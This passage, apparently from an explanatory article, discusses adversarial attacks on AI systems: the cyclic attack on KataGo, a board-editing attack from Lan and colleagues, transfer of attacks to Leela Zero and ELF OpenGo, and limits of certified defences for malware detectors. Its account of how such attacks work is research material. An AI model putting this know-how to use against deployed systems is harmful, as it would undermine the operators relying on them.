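The concentration theorems for images do not apply directly to game playing or malware detection, because they show only that most inputs are a short distance from an error. In Go, the attacker may be unable to reach the nearest misjudged position through legal play. In malware detection, a nearby list of features may not correspond to any working program, while a usable attack may be very far away in the chosen norm. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) makes the same point about certified defences, which need a mathematical description of the allowed changes. Monotonic detectors avoid this difficulty only for features that attackers can't reduce.

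The cyclic attack also differs from faint noise because it leads KataGo into positions that are rare in ordinary games, while image attacks make only small changes to ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues describe a closer parallel to image attacks, from Lan and colleagues (2022). Adding two well-chosen moves to a board made KataGo play poorly when it used fewer than 50 search visits, although the moves barely changed the estimated chance of winning. This attack edits the board directly, which a real opponent cannot do.

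Attacks also transfer between Go programs, but only weakly when the attacker cannot adapt. Wang and colleagues' attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who understood the attacker's strategy did much better and have used it to beat both programs. The weakness is therefore more widely shared among Go programs than these low win rates suggest.
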